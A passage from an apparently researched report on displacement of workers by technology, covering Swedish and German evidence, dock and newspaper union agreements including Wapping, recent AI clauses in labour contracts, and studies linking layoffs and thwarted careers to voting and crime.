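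This decline appears in data on worker flows as a fall in hiring, but a worker who lost a factory job in 2009 and never found another would experience it as a layoff. An occupation can therefore shrink without any rise in layoffs and still leave many workers displaced, because ordinary layoffs become harder to recover from. The same could happen in AI-exposed occupations in the next recession.

Where these workers went next depended on the kind of routine work they had done. According to the VoxEU summary, unemployed office and sales workers, mostly women with more education, became more likely to move up into professional and managerial jobs. Unemployed manual workers more often moved into other routine jobs, which were also in decline, or into low-paid service work such as preparing food. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu find in *Disappearing Routine Jobs* that the groups that left routine work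 account for much of the rise in both low-paid manual work and the number of people without jobs. But in their model, better automation technology by itself explains only a fairly small part of these changes.

### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Swedish records can show what a shrinking occupation costs someone over a career, which American survey data can't because they follow people for only a few months at a time. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed about 877,000 people who were aged 25 to 36 and in work in 1985, and added up their earnings from 1986 to 2013.

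The researchers used American data to decide which occupations had declined. They compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of a Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook that describes hundreds of occupations. An occupation counted as declining if its American employment had fallen by at least 25%, and they matched each one to its Swedish equivalent. The American categories are finer than the later Swedish ones and separate typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. The earlier edition also contains employment forecasts, which let the researchers separate declines that people could have foreseen in 1985 from those they couldn't.

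About 13% of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined, including typists, telephone operators, machine fitters and seamstresses. The researchers compared them with people of the same sex, age, education, county and earnings whose occupations didn't decline. In a stricter version, they also compared people in similar occupations and industries. To check that the two groups were otherwise alike, they looked at the men's test scores from military enlistment and the earnings and schooling of everyone's parents, which differed little after the adjustments.

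| Difference from similar workers in other occupations, 1986–2013 | Personal characteristics only | Also similar occupation and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings | −5% | −2% |
| Time in work | −6 months | −2 months |
| Chance of being in the same occupation in 2013 (percentage points) | −11 | −4.5 |

People in the sample worked for about 23 of the 28 years on average, so even a loss of six months is about 2% of their time in work. The losses were larger during Sweden's deep recession of the early 1990s and again after 2008.

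Edin and colleagues regard 2% to 5% as an upper limit, because workers in other occupations probably gained from the technology that hurt the declining ones. But the comparison could also understate the loss. If typists who lose their jobs all become secretaries, they may hold down the pay of the secretaries they are compared with. When the researchers left out groups of similar occupations in which only some had declined, the estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3% and 6%.

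### Changing occupation

Most workers avoided larger losses by changing occupations. Only 29% of the whole sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and workers who started in declining occupations were roughly half as likely as the others to have stayed. Each additional 10% fall in an occupation's employment reduced workers' chance of staying in it by 7% to 10%, but their career earnings by only about 1%.

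The people who stayed did no worse than those who left. Departures may have kept the number of workers roughly in line with demand, so that pay held up for those who remained. The people who stayed may also have been those with the most to gain from staying.

Workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost much more, 8% to 11% of their career earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of work. Edin and colleagues explain this by assuming that people find a job in a new occupation faster if they are good at it. A poorly paid typist then has weak prospects everywhere and may spend months searching. A simple economic model in which workers change occupation without delay or expense predicts the reverse. The worst typists would lose little, and the best would lose most because few of them would be equally good as cashiers.

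The lowest-paid and highest-paid workers were both more likely than those in the middle to leave a declining occupation, though the estimate for the highest paid is imprecise. The researchers suggest that many of the lowest paid left because they lost their jobs, while the highest paid left by choice. If so, attrition would protect workers who can move to better jobs, and layoffs would fall on the rest.

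### Why the losses are smaller than in a mass layoff

A 2% to 5% loss is far below the 10% to 20% that Davis and von Wachter found for American men after mass layoffs. Edin and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. When an occupation declines gradually, employers can cut jobs through retirements and reduced hiring, and workers can move straight from one job to another. The local economy also avoids the shock of a large plant closing.

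The two figures measure different things, because everyone in Davis and von Wachter's sample had lost a job, while many of the Swedes had not. If one worker in ten lost 20% of career earnings through a layoff and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be only 2%. The Swedish results therefore show that workers in a declining occupation can lose little of their earnings on average, but they don't show that those who are laid off lose little.

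The declines were also very slow. An American occupation that only just met the 25% threshold shrank by about 0.9% a year between 1984 and 2016. In Sweden, employment in the declining occupations ended up 18% to 33% lower than if it had kept pace with similar ones. By 2013, 71% of workers had left their original occupation, which works out to about 4% of those remaining leaving each year. Some of them were laid off, so the voluntary exit rate was lower, but employers still had plenty of room to shrink through attrition. The researchers usually found larger losses when they looked only at occupations that had shrunk by more than 25%.

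AI could reduce employment faster. The 4% decline in the earlier example of a 100,000-person occupation is more than four times as fast as the Swedish study's threshold for a decline. Edin and colleagues warn that rapid progress in machine learning might produce larger losses than they found. They also note that the declines they studied mostly spared highly skilled occupations, whose workers have spent years learning skills that may be worth little elsewhere.

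### Robots in German factories

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied what German employers did when industrial robots took over some of their workers' tasks. They covered 402 local areas from 1994 to 2014 and estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, much as Autor, Dorn and Hanson had done for Chinese imports. Car makers installed by far the most robots, more than 100 extra for every 1,000 workers.

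Each additional robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs and increased employment in other industries by about 2, so total employment hardly changed. Most of the new jobs were in services that local firms buy, such as cleaning, security and computing. Under the more cautious of two methods for calculating uncertainty, neither the loss nor the gain is clearly different from zero. Average local wages fell slightly in manufacturing and rose slightly in services, but these estimates are also imprecise.

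The researchers broke down the change in manufacturing employment by what the workers of 2014 had been doing in 1994. The table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, as a percentage of the area's 1994 manufacturing jobs.

| Situation in 1994 of people working in manufacturing in 2014 | Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| In manufacturing, and still at the same plant | +0.17 |
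| In manufacturing, but now at a different plant | −0.25 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 |
| In another industry in the same area | −0.05 |
| Working in another area | 0.00 |
| Not employed | −0.09 |
| Total | −0.47 |

More than half of the loss came from young people who didn't take factory jobs, about the same share as in the American areas exposed to Chinese imports. Robots made people already in manufacturing more likely to stay with their employer and less likely to move to another factory. These two changes nearly cancel out, and together they account for only a sixth of the loss.

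Employers kept many of these workers by giving them different work. About three-quarters of the increase in people staying at the same plant came from those who changed occupation there. Their new occupations generally paid more, involved fewer routine tasks and employed more graduates.

Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 individual manufacturing workers. They compared workers at the 75th percentile of robot exposure with workers at the 25th. Over twenty years, the more exposed workers spent 171 more days with their original employer. They earned about €3,400 less in total, or 8.7% of one year's pay, but this difference was not statistically significant.

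Machine operators did worse. The same difference in exposure cost them about 41% of a year's pay over the twenty years, or roughly 2% of what the average worker in the sample earned over that time. Managers, engineers and scientists may have gained a little. The researchers conclude that people who had to leave their original plant usually took a pay cut and didn't easily recover. But their calculation is weak evidence for this, because it adds up everything exposed workers earned at other employers, and that total falls when fewer people move, even if those who move are paid as well as before.

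Young people who would once have gone into factories found work in services instead, and many prepared for different careers. In an area with average exposure, robots raised the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree by about half a percentage point and reduced the share with an apprenticeship by slightly less. Dauth and colleagues think young people may even have been better off in the long run, but they didn't measure lifetime earnings, so this is a guess.

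Like the Swedish declines, the German one was slow. Manufacturing employment in the areas studied fell by about 17% in twenty years, or less than 1% a year. The estimates imply that robots accounted for only about 2 percentage points of that fall in an area with average exposure.

### Plants that bought their first robots

Data from individual factories show a different pattern of who lost out. In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (2023), Deng, Müller and colleagues surveyed German plants about their robots and linked the answers to social security records. They compared 116 manufacturing plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with plants that had none.

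Employment rose about 5% at the plants that bought robots and didn't fall in any age group. The number of young workers rose most and, relative to the other plants, was 11% higher in the year the robots arrived and 13% higher a year later. The number of workers aged 55 and over didn't change. The plants also took on more technicians, engineers and managers. The number of workers doing simple manual jobs stayed level, though more of them came and went.

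Deng and colleagues argue that young people learn new tasks more easily and that employers have more time to benefit from teaching them. The researchers reject the idea that robots replace young workers in particular, because in German manufacturing the share of routine tasks in a job hardly varies with the worker's age.

The two studies can both be right if robots reduced youth employment at firms that didn't install them. Suppose two factories in a town each employ 100 people. One buys robots, wins orders from the other and grows to 105, mostly by hiring young people. The other stops hiring and shrinks to 90. Robots have then increased youth employment at the factory that installed them but reduced it across the town as a whole. Deng and colleagues favour this explanation, and they found that the number of young workers was falling at the plants without robots.

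Their sample also leaves out every plant that already had robots in 2014, including the kind of heavily automated car factories that dominate the earlier period. An employer's first robot may affect hiring differently from its thousandth. A plant that expects more orders may both buy robots and hire staff, so the researchers accept that their estimate for total employment could be too high. The number of young workers had begun to rise before the robots arrived, which suggests that the plants were already growing.

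Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted generative AI, the opposite of what happened at the German plants. If AI also lets adopters take business from competitors, junior jobs could be disappearing at the competitors too, and studies that compare the two groups would understate the total loss.

### Early retirement

Employers can also speed up attrition by persuading older workers to retire early. If a factory had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and everyone aged 60 or over accepted an early pension, the workforce would shrink by almost 14% in one year without a layoff. But the factory would have used up six years of retirements at once. Unless it kept offering the same terms, hardly anyone would retire for the next six years, and any further cuts would have to come from resignations or layoffs.

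Germany seems to have used early retirement in this way. Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues, in *Training or Retiring?*, found that robots significantly increased early retirement among manufacturing workers between 1994 and 2014, and that these workers moved from their jobs into retirement without a period of unemployment. This qualifies the finding that robots made incumbents' jobs more secure, because the study that followed individual workers included only people who were under 45 in 1994 and so would have missed most of those who were close to retirement when the robots came. Deng and colleagues also found that older workers left at a higher rate at the plants that bought their first robots.

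In Sweden, people aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost four to eight months of work if their occupation declined, and slightly earlier retirement accounted for about half of the loss.

Whether early retirement counts as attrition depends on who wanted it. A 62-year-old welder who gladly takes a generous pension has left by choice. Import competition in Germany led to something closer to a layoff. Older workers lived on unemployment benefits until they qualified for a pension, an arrangement that Bertermann and colleagues call a "golden handshake". In both cases much of the cost moves from the employer to the public, through pensions or benefits, and the government loses the taxes these people would have paid.

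### Swedish retraining and German works councils

Sweden and Germany both protect workers more than the United States does, which could explain why their incumbents lost so little. Edin and colleagues cite an evaluation that found Sweden's retraining programmes raise earnings. Swedish unions have generally welcomed new technology on the understanding that the state would help those who lost their jobs.

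But retraining can't explain much of the mild result. Under the stricter comparison, an occupation's decline added an average of only about six days of state retraining per worker over 22 years, or ten days for the lowest paid. A few people may have benefited from long courses, but most workers changed occupation without any state retraining, and the lowest paid had heavy losses despite receiving more of it. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers also found modest average losses in the United States, where public retraining is much more limited, although those estimates are less precise.

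German employees can elect works councils, which can agree to changes in pay or conditions to prevent layoffs. Dauth and colleagues had no direct data on works councils, so they compared areas by union membership as a rough measure of how well local workers are protected. In areas with above-average membership, robots increased the number of people staying at their original plant by twice as much as elsewhere, and the fall in manufacturing employment was a third as large.

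The fall in young people entering manufacturing was also about a third as large in the more unionised areas, which suggests that incumbents were not protected at the expense of entrants. Strong unions may have pushed employers to use robots to expand production instead of cutting staff. But the areas may also have differed in other ways, such as the health of their main employers, and the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that outcomes differed between the two groups.

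Robots hurt workers more in the United States. Dauth and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, using a similar method, found that robots there reduced both total employment and wages. Germany lost about half as many factory jobs per robot, and growth in service jobs made up for the loss there but not in the United States. Job protection could explain why German factories kept more of their workers, but it doesn't obviously explain why service firms hired more. Service jobs grew mainly in areas where car makers installed robots, and Germany exports many cars. If the robots made German cars cheaper to produce and foreign customers bought more of them, the car makers would have needed more services from local firms, regardless of job protection.

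## Docks and newspapers, where unions bargained over who would go

The German evidence on unions is indirect because the researchers couldn't see what works councils had agreed, but the contracts on the US West Coast docks and at New York's newspapers show the terms. Employers won the right to use labour-saving machines and in return guaranteed pay or jobs to their existing workers. A London newspaper company brought in similar technology in 1986 by dismissing about 5,500 strikers, and more than a year of picketing and violence followed.

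### The 1960 longshore agreement

Before 1960, work rules on the West Coast docks made employers hire more longshoremen than they needed to load and unload ships. The rules limited the size of each load, made the men handle some cargo more than once and fixed the number of men in a gang. In October 1960 the longshoremen's union, led by Harry Bridges, gave up many of these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, bring in machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men", as long as they didn't overload the men who remained.

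In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. The fund guaranteed longshoremen a minimum number of hours' pay each week if the new methods reduced their work. It also paid for benefits, including early retirement. The union and the employers could jointly make early retirement compulsory, so some men might have had to leave before they wanted to.

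The agreement capped the employers' costs. The pay guarantee didn't apply when work fell because of a slump in trade, and if the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. Employers kept whatever mechanisation saved them beyond their fixed payments. They could also withhold up to $13,650, about one day's contribution, for each day of a strike that broke the agreement, so such a strike would have cost longshoremen part of their own retirement money.

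Cargo grew quickly in the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and longshoremen's hours never fell far enough to trigger the pay guarantee. The agreement's first term is therefore weak evidence of how well it would have protected them if work had collapsed.

Longshoremen struck along the whole coast in 1971, for the first time since 1948, when a second agreement expired and talks stalled. The union wanted a full week's work or pay, no further cuts in gang sizes and more of the container work, and it proposed abolishing the fund. There had been no coastwide strike in the twelve years before the 1960 agreement either, so the peace that followed it may have been due as much to good relations as to the money.

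A 2002 contract repeated the bargain. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reports that at least 400 clerks would lose their positions to new technology but be retrained, and that every unionised dockworker would have a job until retirement. The union expected to shrink as its members retired, though it gained planning work that non-union staff had been doing.

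### Longshoremen without full registration

The 1960 guarantees covered only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks. As these men left, nobody inherited their place in the scheme. *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, an online encyclopedia article, explains that fully registered "A" men had first claim on the available work, followed by partly registered "B" men and then unregistered casual workers. The B men had welfare and holiday benefits under the ordinary contract but couldn't claim anything from the new fund.

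Suppose a port needs 100 men a day and has 70 A men, 20 B men and 10 casuals. If machines reduce the need to 80, the casuals lose all their work and the B men lose half of theirs, while the A men lose none. The whole reduction falls on the least protected workers, though the employer hasn't formally dismissed anyone. Auckland's telephone exchange used temporary operators in much the same way before its cutover. Growth in cargo probably kept many B men and casuals busy in the 1960s, but nobody had promised to pay them if that growth ended.

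### The New York printers' contract

Newspaper printers set type on Linotypes, machines that cast each line in molten metal, until computers made most of that work unnecessary. New York's printers belonged to Typographical Union No. 6, which at first resisted automation. Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) describes a strike in 1962–63 that shut down seven newspapers for 114 days and helped put four of them out of business. The publishers won the right to install some automatic typesetting machines and promised to share the savings. The union later demanded half the wages that a typesetting computer would save the New York Post, and the paper gave up the computer, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

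The terms printers could get depended on their employer's finances. In the mid-1960s the New York Times had already promised to cut their jobs only through attrition, according to Time's *Another Blackout in New York*. But when three struggling papers merged in 1966, the union's president, Bertram Powers, accepted the loss of 400 printers' jobs in return for eight weeks' severance pay, Time reported. The merged paper closed the following year.

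By 1974 the union had lost much of its power to stop a newspaper. When the union struck the Daily News that May, the paper could print two million copies a day without its printers. Yet in July the union won an eleven-year contract, which members approved by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The contract let the Times and the Daily News automate completely. In return, the publishers guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*.

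The job guarantee lasted longer than the contract. Helen Zalph, a Daily News printer whose 1981 interview appears in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, said that she and her colleagues could stay as long as they wanted to work. About half of the printers had gone by then, and those who remained produced almost twice as much. Zalph was grateful for the security but missed the craft, because the computer now handled the typefaces and sizes that printers once had to know. The union had also lost control over who did its work. Printers used to chase anyone else who touched metal type off the floor, but they couldn't see whether a journalist was correcting text on a screen.

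The printers' ages probably made the guarantee cheaper for the publishers. Most of the men who walked out in 1962 were in their forties, so many were approaching retirement by the 1974 contract. The Times still employed one printer covered by the guarantee in 2012.

Employers could speed up the decline by paying people to leave. The Washington Post, which also gave its printers a lifetime job guarantee in 1974, offered buyouts every two or three years, according to the American Postal Worker's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003). The Post had about 1,000 printers in 1974, 800 after the first buyout and 500 by October 1980. The number fell by an average of about 11% a year, faster than the 8% exit rate in the earlier example. The last printers took severance packages after late 2000.

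A guarantee of this kind depended on good relations with the employer. Detroit's newspapers also promised their printers lifetime jobs in 1974, according to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site, but the printers became part of a strike by about 2,500 workers in 1995. The unions offered to return to work unconditionally in February 1997. By the time the printers' union, part of the CWA, reached a settlement for 130 printers, the papers had called back only about 75.

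### The Wapping dispute

London's print unions had more power over hiring than New York employers were used to, and they had often gone on strike to keep it. Blissett's *Fatally Divided* explains that they decided how many people worked each shift and chose the only applicant for each vacancy at News International, Rupert Murdoch's company, which published The Times, The Sun and two Sunday papers. The company equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, while telling the unions it was for a new newspaper. Activists who had heard otherwise from workers fitting out the building called a meeting in June 1985 to share their evidence, but the officials representing the company's production staff didn't come.

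News International's print workers went on strike on 24 January 1986. The company dismissed them and moved production to Wapping. *The Wapping Dispute*, by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, puts the number of dismissals at 5,500 and reports that 670 new printers did work that had once employed 6,800 people. These were not strictly layoffs, because the company dismissed people for striking. But it no longer wanted about nine-tenths of the jobs, so most of the strikers would have had no work to return to.

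The unions picketed the plant for 54 weeks but never stopped the company from distributing its papers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *End of Wapping-big press dispute*. Police made 1,262 arrests. Counts of injured officers range from 410, in Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)*, to the Monitor's figure of more than 570. On the first anniversary about 12,000 people marched to the plant, and 153 people were hurt in the violence that weekend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

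The unions gave up in February 1987. News International was threatening to take them to court over unlawful mass picketing, and the case could have bankrupted them. They had rejected several offers of compensation during the dispute. The company gave the dismissed workers four weeks to apply for it individually, and refused to recognise the print unions at Wapping.

### Why London didn't get New York's deal

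New York and London differed in more than their use of attrition or dismissals, so that choice alone may not explain why one was peaceful and the other violent. Attrition would have been far too slow for News International. Even at the Washington Post's pace, which included buyouts, going from 6,800 workers to 670 would have taken about twenty years. The New York contract also covered only printers, while the London cuts affected press operators, clerks and the staff who sent the papers out as well.

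The law also differed, because Britain had recently restricted secondary action, in which a union puts pressure on companies outside the dispute. News International won injunctions against the print unions for unlawful secondary action, and when the unions refused to stop, the High Court seized their assets. Several historians think the strike was unwinnable because of the law and because the technology had made the strikers replaceable. Others blame splits between and within the unions. Blissett, a former union official who interviewed many of those involved, also blames personal hatreds among the union leaders.

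Murdoch may not have wanted a deal. A speaker at a seminar published by History & Policy (2011) argued that the union leaders sought a settlement throughout, while Murdoch, backed by the government, stood to gain from defeating them in public. The unions had missed an earlier chance. One of them had adopted a national policy of accepting more flexible working in return for job security, similar to the New York bargain, but its London newspaper branches refused to carry it out. They had won a year-long dispute at The Times in 1979 and probably expected to win again.

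Employers have the most reason to pay for workers' consent when they can't operate without those workers. A shipping company can't easily move a port, but News International had a second plant ready. So did American Safety Razor, which moved from Brooklyn to Virginia in 1954–55. Freeman (2021) recounts in *A Useful and Remunerative Job* that the company verbally agreed to severance and early retirement payments, then withdrew them after 600 workers occupied the factory. Six months after the factory closed, 74% of the union members surveyed were still unemployed.

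The Daily News could publish without its printers in 1974 but still agreed to employ them for life. Perhaps the publishers thought it was worth guaranteeing jobs to an ageing group of workers to end years of strikes. Union strength therefore doesn't fully explain which employers chose attrition. Their choice also depended on how many jobs they wanted to cut and how quickly.

### What the agreements meant for newcomers

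The old rules on gang sizes and typesetting protected posts. When a longshoreman retired, the gang still needed the same number of men, so a younger man got the job. The 1960 and 1974 agreements instead protected the people who held those posts, and each post could disappear when its holder left. Existing members were giving up posts that future workers could have filled in return for protection for themselves, and the future workers had no vote.

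Vanity Fair reports that the 1974 deal kept the New York union from bringing younger printers into the composing rooms. Freeman, a historian, similarly concludes that the unions of five groups of New York workers, including printers and longshoremen, had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar work for the next generation.

Newcomers might not have done better under another arrangement. London's dismissals closed the trade to them just as firmly, apart from the few hundred new jobs at Wapping. If the New York printers had kept their old rules, the extra costs might have closed more newspapers. The young people who would have become printers also had years to choose something else, and nobody seems to have traced what they did. Nationally, the typographical union's membership fell from 101,289 in 1974 to 77,148 in 1982, according to the Alicia Patterson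 Foundation. That is about 3.3% a year, slow enough for attrition to absorb in many occupations.

### Recent agreements on AI

The largest recent example covers about 62,000 workers at Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital operator. In August 2025 Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed on the terms in their *AI and Technology* (2025). Staff ratified the wider settlement in April 2026 after nearly eleven months of bargaining (Holmes and Peasnall, *Alliance union agreements ratified*, 2026).

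The AI article creates a task force of five union and five management members, which discusses new technology and makes recommendations but has no veto. Kaiser must also tell the unions before it uses AI to monitor productivity or performance. The article does not itself limit layoffs. It refers to existing agreements for effects on jobs, including one on employment and income security.

Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* that the hardest question was when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say from the moment managers defined a problem that AI might solve. Managers doubted that this was practical, because some plans were confidential and many departments made their own decisions about technology. Kaiser has worked in formal partnership with its unions for 29 years, so other employers may find it hard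 to reach even this much agreement.

The wording of a contract at Solid State Books, a bookshop in Washington, goes further. It allows AI to enhance employees' work but not to replace or displace human labour, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026). Read broadly, that would stop the shop from giving a departing bookseller's work to AI, which would protect applicants as well as current staff. But it would be hard to prove that the shop had left a post empty because of AI rather than poor sales. The contract covers seven people and lasts three years.

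Dockworkers on the US East Coast have protected jobs more directly by winning a moratorium on the full automation of some port operations. SpaceDaily describes such victories as exceptional because most American unions lack the bargaining power of dockworkers or film actors. Public-sector unions in Ontario are also seeking AI protections, but an arbitration ruling there shows that employers are resisting, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

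An agreement would reliably protect entrants only if it fixed a number of posts or trainees, as the old gang sizes did. In 1960, West Coast shipping employers agreed to a $29 million fund, built up over several years, to escape such rules. Neither the Kaiser article nor the bookshop's AI clause sets such a number.

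## Political and social unrest after layoffs and after blocked careers

Researchers usually judge a society's stability by votes for anti-establishment parties, protest and violence, crime, and trust in institutions. American and European areas that faced the most competition from Chinese imports moved to the political right, and Brazilian men committed more crimes after mass layoffs. Germans whose careers fell short of what their upbringing had led them to expect were somewhat more likely to abstain or vote for radical parties. These studies measure different things in different countries, so we can't tell from them whether layoffs or blocked careers do more political damage.

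### Voting in areas hit by imports

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, asked whether American areas that lost factory work to China began to vote differently. They compared an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress rose about 15 percentage points more in the more exposed area. Moderate Democrats' losses equaled about half of that gain, and 86% of it by 2016.

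The effect on vote shares was much smaller than the effect on who won seats, because a small shift in votes can change the winner. In the same kind of comparison, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about one extra percentage point both from 2000 to 2008 and from 2000 to 2016. Both estimates fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Even so, one percentage point can decide a close election. Autor and colleagues calculate that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and the presidency in 2016. The calculation assumes that imports affected the election only through how people in exposed areas voted.

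Conservative Republicans gained in majority-white counties, while liberal Democrats gained in majority-nonwhite ones. People in exposed areas also watched more Fox News and gave more money to candidates at both ends of the political spectrum. The researchers call their evidence for this realignment "strong though not definitive".

*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) found a similar shift in 76 elections across fifteen Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Radical-right parties won about 0.7 percentage points more of the vote in a region at the 75th percentile of growth in Chinese imports than in one at the 25th. The difference in import growth between the two regions was about €50 per worker over two years, and radical-right parties averaged 5% of the vote at the time.

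Service and public-sector workers in the exposed European regions moved to the right about as much as everyone else, although imports of manufactured goods didn't threaten their jobs directly. Colantone and Stanig infer that people vote partly on how their area is doing. Layoffs can therefore change the votes of many people who haven't lost a job.

The exposed American areas had both factory closures and a lasting shortage of factory jobs for young people, so these political results may not be the effect of layoffs alone. Conservative Republicans kept their gains through 2016, well after import growth had slowed. Lasting anger about closures would explain that, but so would a generation being unable to get the jobs its parents had.

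### Crime after a layoff

The evidence on crime is easier to tie to layoffs because it tracks individuals. Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, linked men's employment records to criminal court cases from 2009 to 2017 and compared men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who kept theirs. In the year after the layoff, displaced men were 23% more likely to commit a crime, and the difference lasted through all four years of follow-up. Crimes with an economic motive rose 43% and violent crimes 17%. Sons who lived with a displaced father also committed more crimes.

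These increases are from a small base, since few men commit a crime in any given year. The whole effect came from young men and men who had been in their jobs only a short time, while education and earnings made no difference. Young and recently hired workers tend to have little saved and receive less severance pay.

The researchers used a rule in Brazil's unemployment insurance to test whether benefits reduce crime after a layoff. Workers who have claimed before can claim again only if at least 16 months separate the two layoffs. Men just above and just below that limit are otherwise alike, but only those above it receive benefits, which replace about 80% of their pay for up to five months. In the first six months after a layoff, the eligible men committed 21% less crime than the ineligible men, enough to offset the increase in crime caused by losing the job. The difference disappeared as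 soon as the benefits ran out.

Britto and colleagues attribute the crime to lack of cash and the stress of losing a job, rather than mainly to idleness. Unemployment benefits let people search longer before they take a new job, so men on benefits should have committed more crime if idleness were the main cause.

Brazil is poorer and more violent than Europe or the United States, so the result may not hold there. A Danish study that Britto and colleagues cite found that benefits had no effect on crime when claimants didn't have to train or look for work.

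The Brazilian study covers only men who had formal jobs, so it can't show whether people who never get a first job would behave the same way. Like the young Brazilians, they have few savings, and they usually have no benefits. But they haven't suddenly lost an income they had built their lives around, and many live with their parents.

### Workers who keep a threatened job

When an occupation shrinks by attrition, some people keep their jobs while the work around them disappears. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) used surveys that followed the same people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to compare workers who stayed in routine jobs with those who left or lost them. Those who stayed were drawn to right-wing populist parties because they feared losing their place in society. Workers who lost their jobs cared more about economic help. In an early summary of the research, Kurer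 reported that support for these parties faded once voters left routine work.

This complicates the idea that attrition spares incumbents. Kurer points out that many routine workers keep their jobs until they retire. Their jobs are fairly safe, but they fall behind others in pay and status. A bookkeeper in a department that hasn't hired anyone for five years has taken no pay cut and isn't counted as displaced. On Kurer's evidence, that bookkeeper may be more likely than a laid-off former colleague to vote for a populist party.

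*Who Is Left Behind?* finds that people turn to the populist radical right when their income falls behind other people's, which can happen even if their own finances don't get worse. Silja Häusermann argues in *Dualization and Electoral Realignment* that unemployed people and those in insecure jobs mostly don't vote, and that the rise of right-wing populism comes from industrial workers who used to be well protected.

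Kurer studied semi-skilled workers in the lower middle class, but many workers exposed to AI have degrees. Graduates are much less likely to support radical-right parties. If programmers and analysts begin to fear losing status, they may therefore express that fear differently.

### Careers that fall short of expectations

Entrants have no old job to compare with their new one, but they do have expectations. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, estimated these from a long-running survey of German households. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the status of a person's occupation from their father's job and education and from their own childhood circumstances, such as where they lived and their school grades. They then calculated:

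status shortfall = status predicted from childhood − status achieved

The status index combines the typical education and pay of each occupation. If a doctor's son has a predicted score of 60 and works in a job that scores 45, his shortfall is 15, or about one standard deviation. Predicted status is only a stand-in for what people hoped for. A smaller group had said in the survey at 17 what career they wanted, and their shortfall measured against those answers closely tracked their shortfall measured against predicted status.

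In the 2017 German election, people with a shortfall one standard deviation larger were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to abstain, and more likely by a similar amount to support a radical party. They were about 3 points less likely to support a mainstream party. About 14% of the sample voted for a radical party, so the difference in radical support is noticeable but modest. The comparisons are between people with similar incomes and education, so they don't simply show that poorer people vote differently.

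Whether protest voters turned to the radical right or the radical left depended on their background. Those without degrees, and those whose fathers had low- or middle-skilled jobs, turned to the radical right. People whose careers fell short of their high-status fathers' leaned towards the radical left, though this estimate is imprecise. The link between falling short and radical voting was strong among men and weak among women, perhaps partly because the model compared women's careers with their fathers'.

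A graduate who can't get into law or software because firms have stopped hiring beginners would have a shortfall of this kind, but so would someone who was laid off at 40 and took a worse job, and the study doesn't separate the two. It also examines votes in only one election, so it is hard to be sure that the disappointment came before the political views.

A rough calculation suggests that the direct effect on elections would be small. Suppose AI leaves a fifth of the Americans who finish their education over ten years, about 8 million people, one standard deviation below their expectations. At the German rate, 80,000 to 160,000 more of them would vote for a radical candidate, at most about 0.1% of the votes in a presidential election. This leaves out parents whose children can't find work. In the European import study, people outside the threatened industries reacted about as strongly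 as those in them, so the total effect could be several times larger.

The effect might also fade. Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that people who grow up expecting less will be less disappointed. If so, AI would cause the most resentment among those who chose a career before its prospects worsened.

### Beliefs formed in a recession

People who start work during a recession may keep the political views they form then. In *Growing Up in a Recession*, Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2009) tested a theory from psychology that political beliefs form mainly between the ages of 18 and 25 and change little afterwards. Using surveys from 1972 to 2010, they compared Americans of the same age who had grown up in different regions, since recessions hit some regions harder than others.

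People who had lived through a recession at that age were more likely to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort. They wanted the government to do more for the poor and tended to vote for left-wing parties, and the effect lasted. In some regions and years, it could account for up to 15% of the probability of voting for a Democratic presidential candidate. Surveys from 37 countries gave similar results. Those who had lived through a recession also had less confidence in public institutions, according to NBER's *Growing up in a Recession*, which summarises the original version of the study.

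Giuliano and Spilimbergo later reviewed the wider literature in *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (2024) and reached a different conclusion, that bad economic shocks generally move people to the right. The review covers trade shocks and inflation as well as recessions, so the kind of shock may matter. It does confirm that shocks have stronger and longer-lasting effects on young adults than on older people.

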